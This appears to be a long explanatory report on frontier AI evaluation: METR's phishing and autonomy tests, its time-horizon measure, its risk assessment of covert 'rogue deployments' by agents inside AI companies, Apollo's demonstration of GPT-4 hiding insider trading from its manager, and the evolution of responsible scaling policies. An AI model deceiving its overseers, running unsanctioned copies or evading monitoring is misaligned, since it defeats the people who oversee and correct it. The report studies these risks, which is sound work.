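In the phishing task, an agent had to obtain the Harvard password of a student who had agreed to take part. It took more than a hundred actions and wrote a polished invitation to a university event. But when it delegated the background research to a copy of itself, it didn't mention that the student was at Harvard, and the copy researched a different person with the same name.

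Human overseers watched the runs and sometimes stepped in. They redirected phishing emails to themselves and played the part of the victim. They also overrode refusals, since both models had been trained to decline unethical requests. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, the overseer changed the sentence to say that the agent would make a plan, then let the run continue. Overseers did this ten times in the phishing run, in about 6% of the agent's actions. They overrode refusals because the researchers wanted to know what the models were able to do, rather than what they tended to do, and a criminal with a stolen copy could train the refusals away.

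Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. But they thought that fine-tuning the same models could produce substantially better agents, and that their results gave little assurance about a new generation trained with, say, a hundred times as much effective computing power, unless somebody tested it during training. Such a result could support the release of one model, but the next would need its own tests.

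### Measuring ability in human working time

Twelve tasks with three possible scores also made a poor scale, because if one model completed four tasks and its successor completed six, nobody could say how much closer to danger the successor was. In March 2025 METR proposed a more general measure. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR colleagues wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and suggested comparing models with people.

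METR took tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR then paid skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they could. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

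AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the length of the task. A simple version of the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *b*, and this defines the horizon. To take an invented case, a model with a horizon of one hour and *b* = 1 would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

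Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it grew about 3.3-fold per year (2^(12/7)). At that rate, it would reach about two and three-quarter hours after one year and nine hours after two.

The measure quickly became popular. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, noted that METR's chart had spread from AI forecasters on social media to the *Financial Times*, and objected that an intriguing graph need not mean very much. The measure is also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, so it does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. The model also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon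 of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. So the horizon is a better guide to how fast models are improving at well-defined computer work than to which jobs they could do.

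### Why measurement became harder

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised the measure with a larger set of tasks and moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a free tool from the British government's institute. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, but progress since 2024 now looked much faster, with a doubling time of 89 days, or about a 17-fold increase each year.

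Models were also nearing the top of the scale. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had recently joined METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be around 24 hours at the end of 2026. In early March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for its predecessor of ten weeks earlier. The margin of error on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

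The margin was wide because METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it well. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show where it would start to fail. METR had also often estimated how long the longest tasks would take humans, without timing anyone. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could therefore tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

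Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of human labor. If METR wanted three successful human attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks, it would need 150 weeks of skilled work, or about three years of one person's time, before testing any models.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), focused on abilities that could speed up AI research itself. The researchers added much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they would take a person, and more open-ended ones. On tasks that a program can check, the fast trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

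| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | about 3.3 times |
| Since 2024, as METR estimated it in January 2026 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The two faster estimates differ a good deal, so the exact rate depends on which models and tasks are included. It is much clearer that progress has sped up. Going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about five and a half doublings, which happened in about 20 months but would have taken more than three years at the old rate.

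Results on open-ended work were less clear. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that models were only just becoming useful at designing evaluations. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

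Such tasks are harder to use as a scale because the score depends on the opinions of a few experts, who may disagree or change their standards and can read only so many proposals. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. That same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. A forecast based only on the original chart could therefore overstate how much of a research job a model can take over.

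### From testing models to reviewing companies

METR had meanwhile started to ask how models behave and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. A model's safety depends more on these questions when capability tests can no longer rule out a danger. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) divided its work into capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. Its monitoring work examines how well automated systems can watch what AI agents do.

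The largest result so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts METR could disclose, and then published a joint assessment.

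The assessment concerns a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. As in a criminal investigation, METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means to start one, whether they might have a motive, and whether the safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

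When the team tested GPT-4 in 2023, it could say that the model failed at the necessary tasks. By 2026, METR's reassurance rested largely on the limits of what agents could do against a company's defences, which an outsider can examine only with the company's help. The terms were better than before, since the companies had no right to approve the joint report. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, and METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

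METR also began to review documents in which developers make their own case about risk. In May 2026 it published a review of how Anthropic's February risk report dealt with the danger that automated research could greatly speed up AI development (METR, 2026). METR issued an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

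The November review drew on much more confidential information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it disagreed with the company on one point, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

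A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase.

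Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement much more for a review of this kind than for a test like the password search, whose result anyone with the same model can reproduce.

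The newest part of METR's work is investigating incidents, which it now lists alongside evaluations among its services to developers. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how to anticipate others like it. Investigating an incident can show what an agent did in a real setting, which tests can only imitate, but it happens too late to prevent the harm that incident caused.

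### Apollo Research and other evaluators

Marius Hobbhahn and others founded Apollo Research in London in 2023. METR had first tested whether a model could survive without human help, while Apollo started out mainly concerned with deceptive alignment, and so with whether a model would mislead the people in charge of it.

In a demonstration that year, Apollo put GPT-4 in the role of a stock trader at an invented company that was under pressure to make money. The model received an illegal insider tip, often traded on it, and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Nobody had told it to lie, which answers one of the doubts about the CAPTCHA episode. But the researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model, so the result does not show how common such behaviour would be in ordinary use. Apollo later tested models for OpenAI before release, including o1 in 2024.

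By 2026 the two organisations' subjects overlapped, because METR had to study how agents tend to behave to assess whether they had a motive for a rogue deployment. Other evaluators specialise in one kind of danger. SecureBio, an American non-profit, works on biological risks, and the company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, works on cyberattacks. Their work requires experts whom a general evaluator would find it hard to keep on staff.

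### Research questions and outside requests

METR's main ideas seem to have come from its own research questions. ARC was looking for people to test models for power-seeking in July 2022, a month before OpenAI began to recruit outside experts for GPT-4, so it did not take up the subject at a company's request. METR also developed the time horizon in response to a researcher's complaint about benchmarks. METR says it sometimes measures a model "just out of curiosity", although it prioritizes measurements that people will use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

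Developers had more influence over when and how METR could do the work. A team that wants to test an unreleased model has to wait for an invitation and accept the version and tools that the company offers. METR's reviews of risk reports depend on the company even more, because the company writes the reports. In at least one case, an Anthropic employee started a separate project in which a red team worked inside the company, and METR later used some of the findings in its joint report. METR also came up with the proposal that developers tie their safeguards to measured abilities, which then created demand for the tests.

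Requests from governments came later and were more specific. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. It also works with the British institute and belongs to a consortium that the American one set up. METR says the contract provides only a small part of its income, most of which comes from donations. It is therefore unlikely that METR took up the subject for government money, especially since the team began its work in 2022, before any of these offices existed.

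## Why did AI developers tie their safety rules to test results?

When ARC Evals tested GPT-4, OpenAI had not promised to do anything in particular if the model succeeded. A year later, developers began to publish rules that listed the abilities that would require them to add safeguards, and committed them to stop if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted such rules between September 2023 and May 2024. This gave evaluations a definite use, because the companies needed a way to tell when their promises applied.

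### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment has five parts. The developer names a threat, sets a capability threshold at which the threat becomes serious, and chooses a test for whether a model has reached that threshold. It then lists the safeguards such a model needs and says what will happen if they are missing, usually a delay to release or further development.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, uses as an example the threat that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and hardly any of them want to. A model that could guide a beginner step by step, diagnosing mistakes from photographs of the work, would greatly increase the number of people able to make one.

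Karnofsky's threshold is based on a person with a college education, no deep expertise in the subject, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

The developer of such a model would have to release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from getting this advice. It would also have to store the model's parameters securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone with the parameters can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

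The ideal test would be to recruit people who fit the description, give them laboratory equipment and the model, and ask them to make the weapon. A second group would get textbooks and search engines but no model. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky suggests substitutes. Participants could do harmless laboratory work that resembles the hardest steps. Researchers could also have a human expert stand in for the model over Slack, see where people need help, and turn the transcripts into questions for a real model. The cheapest substitute is to ask a model questions about biology and chemistry, and most tests in 2024 were of this kind.

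### Why so much depends on the test

If the test misses a dangerous ability, the rest of the commitment never takes effect. The developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards and believes it has kept its promise. False alarms also do harm, because they delay useful products and lead people to ignore later ones.

Even the ideal experiment would be slow and expensive. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that a participant's true chance of success was below 10% would need 29 participants, all of whom failed. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of all 29 failing would be 0.9 to the power 29, or just under 5%. On Karnofsky's figures, the participants' budgets would total $1.45 million, not counting the comparison group. The work would take six months, and at the fastest rate METR has estimated, the length of the tasks that models can complete would roughly quadruple in that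 time.

Cheap tests avoid the delay, but a high score on one leaves the danger neither shown nor ruled out, as with WMDP.

Developers can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy defined the margin in terms of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic was to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and the tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold. A model that barely passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5. This works if developers can predict how a dangerous ability grows with computing power, which Ganguli and colleagues had found hard to do for particular skills.

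### ARC Evals' proposal

The general idea came largely from ARC Evals, the team now called METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, but ARC Evals had already been consulting several parties about such policies, so the order of publication is a poor guide to who influenced whom.

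ARC Evals wanted a good policy to have five components:

- *Limits*: the observations that would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue.
- *Protections*: the parts of the developer's current safeguards that it needs to contain catastrophic risk.
- *Evaluation*: the procedures for catching early warning signs in time.
- *Response*: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it cannot improve the protections quickly.
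- *Accountability*: how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its commitments and criticise them, and how to prevent rushed or hidden changes to the policy.

The proposal was meant to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The first group expected dangerous abilities to appear soon, so they could expect the policy to lead to a pause. The second group expected the tests to find nothing, in which case the policy would require little more than the testing. Both could sign the same document without agreeing on a forecast, and the 2022 forecasting tournament had shown that such common ground was rare.

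ARC Evals said its argument held only if the evaluations were "sufficiently accurate", and this condition is the argument's weakest point. People who expect a catastrophe have little reason to accept a test that might miss the danger. Karnofsky later conceded that the approach probably cannot be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent. At the other extreme, some people doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's benefits and drawbacks in advance.

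ARC Evals also had practical reasons. A company that has to name the ability it fears and the safeguard it would need can start planning and hiring for that safeguard. Companies could also try out procedures quickly, and regulators could later adopt the ones that worked. ARC Evals expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run.

It also proposed an escape clause for a developer whose rivals were moving ahead quickly. The developer could continue in some circumstances if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried every alternative, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

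### Three developers adopt the idea

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the American government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left most of ASL-4 and above for later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later introduced their own frameworks.

| First policy | What triggers stricter safeguards | What the developer does if they are not ready |
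|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | A model has abilities that call for the next AI Safety Level | Pauses release and development as needed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | A model scores "high" or "critical" in one of four categories of risk | Does not release a model that still scores "high" after safeguards, and stops developing one that still scores "critical" |
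| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Puts release or development on hold, or adds measures such as more precise early tests |

Under OpenAI's wording, a model could know a great deal about weapons and still count as "medium" if its safeguards kept that knowledge from users. OpenAI therefore needed to measure the safeguards as well as the model's knowledge. The usual method is to have a red team try to break the safeguards, and to approve them only if the team fails.

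Google DeepMind promised the least in this first version. It listed possible safeguards without tying each to a capability level, and would choose among them case by case. The phrase about additional measures also gave it an alternative to stopping.

These policies could benefit developers in several ways. Anthropic (2026) wrote that in 2023 it had hoped its policy would lead staff to prioritize safeguards by requiring them before a model could launch. It also hoped that other developers would copy the policy and that governments might base laws on it. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped the evidence could persuade others to act. It expected to need their help because it doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone.

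Some evidence supports the first of these effects. Anthropic said its security, red-teaming and other teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. On the second effect, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes how competition for staff can spread good practice. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This account is plausible, but Amodei is also defending the company's record.

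A less flattering explanation is that the promises required little of developers at first. In 2023 no model was close to the thresholds, so a developer could commit to a future pause without delaying any product. Karnofsky presented this as an advantage because it made agreement possible. It also meant that nobody would learn how firm a promise was until keeping it required a sacrifice.

### The dispute of October 2023

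The proposal soon divided people who were worried about AI. Simeon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, attacked it in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In established risk management, an organisation first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept, then shows that its measures keep the risk below that level. Campos complained that the new policies skipped the first step. Anthropic, for example, promised security good enough that attackers other than states were "unlikely" to steal a model, but did not say how unlikely. Campos thought that such vagueness let companies promise a lot and deliver little, and he wanted to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments".

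Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that, unlike a simple call to pause, these policies specify what a developer must do before it can start again. He also thought companies would more readily accept a pause that depended on future evidence than one that began immediately. Governments could later make the same conditions binding on everyone.

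Christiano took a position between them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He argued that good policies could greatly reduce the risk, and that even early ones like Anthropic's created some urgency about safeguards. But he thought they would not remove the risk, and that an effective global pause would reduce it further, though it would have major drawbacks and be very difficult politically. He supported the policies partly because they seemed likely to make good regulation easier, and would have had serious reservations if they made it harder.

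ARC Evals edited its proposal on 26 October after readers worried that people would take it to mean such policies were a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one. METR records the change in a footnote and adds that team members had different opinions on both subjects.

Campos was right that the wording would cause trouble, though numbers might not have solved the problem. A limit of 10% is better than "substantially" because people can argue about whether it is too high, but a company would still need an experiment that could distinguish 5% from 15%. Without a direct test, someone has to estimate the risk, as engineers do for rare accidents. Engineers base those estimates on a long record of component failures, and nobody had a comparable record for language models.

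The next three years partly tested both arguments. Hubinger's depended on companies keeping the promise once it began to put them at a disadvantage, and Christiano's depended on governments taking over before that happened.

### The rules meet the first tests

Within a year, Anthropic found parts of its policy hard to follow. A list on its policy page, dated October 2024, describes four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Staff had changed the tasks in the autonomy tests without updating the policy, though the rules arguably required an update. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not give confident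 predictions of that kind.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created much risk. The delay in testing does look trivial, and Anthropic said the extra days had improved the tests. The problem with the buffer was more serious, because the buffer was supposed to make it safe to keep training between tests.

The second version of the policy, published the same month, gave Anthropic more flexibility. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often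 instead of improving them.

At the same time, Anthropic stopped using autonomous replication, the ability ARC Evals had chosen to study, as a threshold. Anthropic had used it as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and now thought that replication at the levels it had first considered would not require ASL-3 safeguards. Replication instead became a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

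The most important test of the system came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. These included classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring them, although it had not established that it had.

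The best evidence that if-then commitments can work comes from Anthropic. The company named an ability and a set of safeguards, built the safeguards, including classifiers, over about a year and a half, and put them in place when its test results were no longer reassuring. Some other developers then adopted similar classifiers. Because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic reported that their costs were reasonable, the episode does not show what the company would have done if they had been unaffordable or unfinished.

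Anthropic had also narrowed the standard about a week before the release, when version 2.2 of its policy took effect. Under the new version, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect a model against sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but when a company changes its own rule days before the rule applies, outsiders have difficulty telling whether it was fixing a mistake or making the rule easier to meet.

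In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It said models did not gain abilities in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version had committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under version 3, whether Anthropic paused could depend on what its competitors did.

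Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that tests had left its models in a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A large trial of laboratory work that Anthropic had supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company concluded that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

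The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level in America. The third was that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

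Anthropic had wanted its thresholds to create agreement about when to act. The first reason explains why they did not, but it does not by itself justify dropping the pause. In May 2025 the company faced the same kind of ambiguity about biological weapons and resolved it by adding safeguards. That precaution was feasible, but precaution is much harder when the safeguard may not exist, or when using it would mean pausing while competitors continue. The second and third reasons therefore seem to explain more of the change than the limits of the tests do.

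Anthropic's policy rests mainly on a concern about competition. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, since total risk depends on what every developer does. But any developer can make it, and if each one withdraws its promise because the others might not keep theirs, none will set the example that the policies were supposed to provide. Anthropic's change also went further than ARC Evals' escape clause, which a developer could use only once rivals had become a serious danger and no alternatives remained.

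Some critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Someone might, for example, have taken a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document. Both points can be true, which suggests that nobody should rely on a policy as a firm guarantee if the company can rewrite it by itself.

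### What Anthropic promises now

On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as its current policy. In it, Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to provide whatever others do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for any model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In most other cases, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make rather than a fixed list of safeguards, because it found such lists too rigid.

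Two promises to delay remain. Both depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | It delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
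| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It delays as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one of them is careless | No promised delay |

The last row follows from the other two but is not in the policy. It describes a close race in which some developers cut corners, the situation safety researchers have usually feared most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must approve the decision. The company must also state openly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk.

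The new policy puts more weight on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers its models' abilities, the threats they could pose and the safeguards in place. It also publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that a company can make progress on non-binding goals, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

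How far a written argument can be trusted depends on who checks it. In May 2026, METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the survey framed them poorly. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and is heavily redacted, but METR carried out this review before any model had met that condition.

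Anthropic's policy had allowed for rivals' behaviour well before version 3. In a footnote to version 2.0, from October 2024, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also reduced its four levels of risk to two, "high" and "critical", and stopped tracking persuasion as a category.

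In February 2025, Google DeepMind filled part of the gap in its first framework by recommending a level of security for each critical capability. It also said that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers took similar steps. A third version in September 2025 added a capability level for harmful manipulation. By then, all three companies still used measured abilities to trigger safeguards, but each had also allowed for weaker safeguards depending on what competitors did.

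### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much the original idea has changed. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of progress also meets it, even if no single model could replace the staff.

This second route requires AI abilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, which Anthropic defines as two years of ordinary progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make training three times as efficient, the combined increase is ninefold per year. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Automated research must also plausibly be a large part of the cause, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress even more.

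No benchmark can measure this directly. Someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, and decide how much of the difference automation caused. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The difficulty became public in the autumn. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of a warning in the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In early November, the company wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold but was uncertain. On 10 November, it wrote in the filing that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

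The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. This is sensible, since benchmark results come only after the research that produced them. But outsiders now have to judge a forecast, and Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence for it.

Reviewers had already disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the company's private August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from METR's public assessment that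 Anthropic had already crossed it. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, small choices about the baseline can decide whether the rule applies.

Under the current policy, Anthropic would respond to crossing the threshold mainly by carrying out its own plans. It intends to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and outside review of its risk reports. ARC Evals had suggested in 2023 that a policy might commit a developer to pause indefinitely if its AI could automate AI research and so cause rapid acceleration.

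On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed training. In April, Anthropic had clarified in its policy that it could pause even when no commitment required it to.

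Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), but a single day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. Amodei still regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants laws that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the speed of progress. Christiano argued in 2023 that voluntary policies would need regulation behind them, and Anthropic, which adopted the first such policy, has come to much the same view.

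## Why did governments set up institutes to test models?

The British and American governments started with testing rather than regulation. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, five months before Anthropic published its policy, and made it a permanent institute that November. The United States announced its own institute in the same week. Neither institute could stop a release or make a company hand over a model.

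### How Britain built a testing team

The taskforce started with £100 million. Ministers wanted it to make advanced AI safe, but also to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI industry. ChatGPT had been released about five months earlier. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called that release a "Sputnik moment for humanity".

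In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, already took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Two months earlier, he had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing down the race to "God-like AI".

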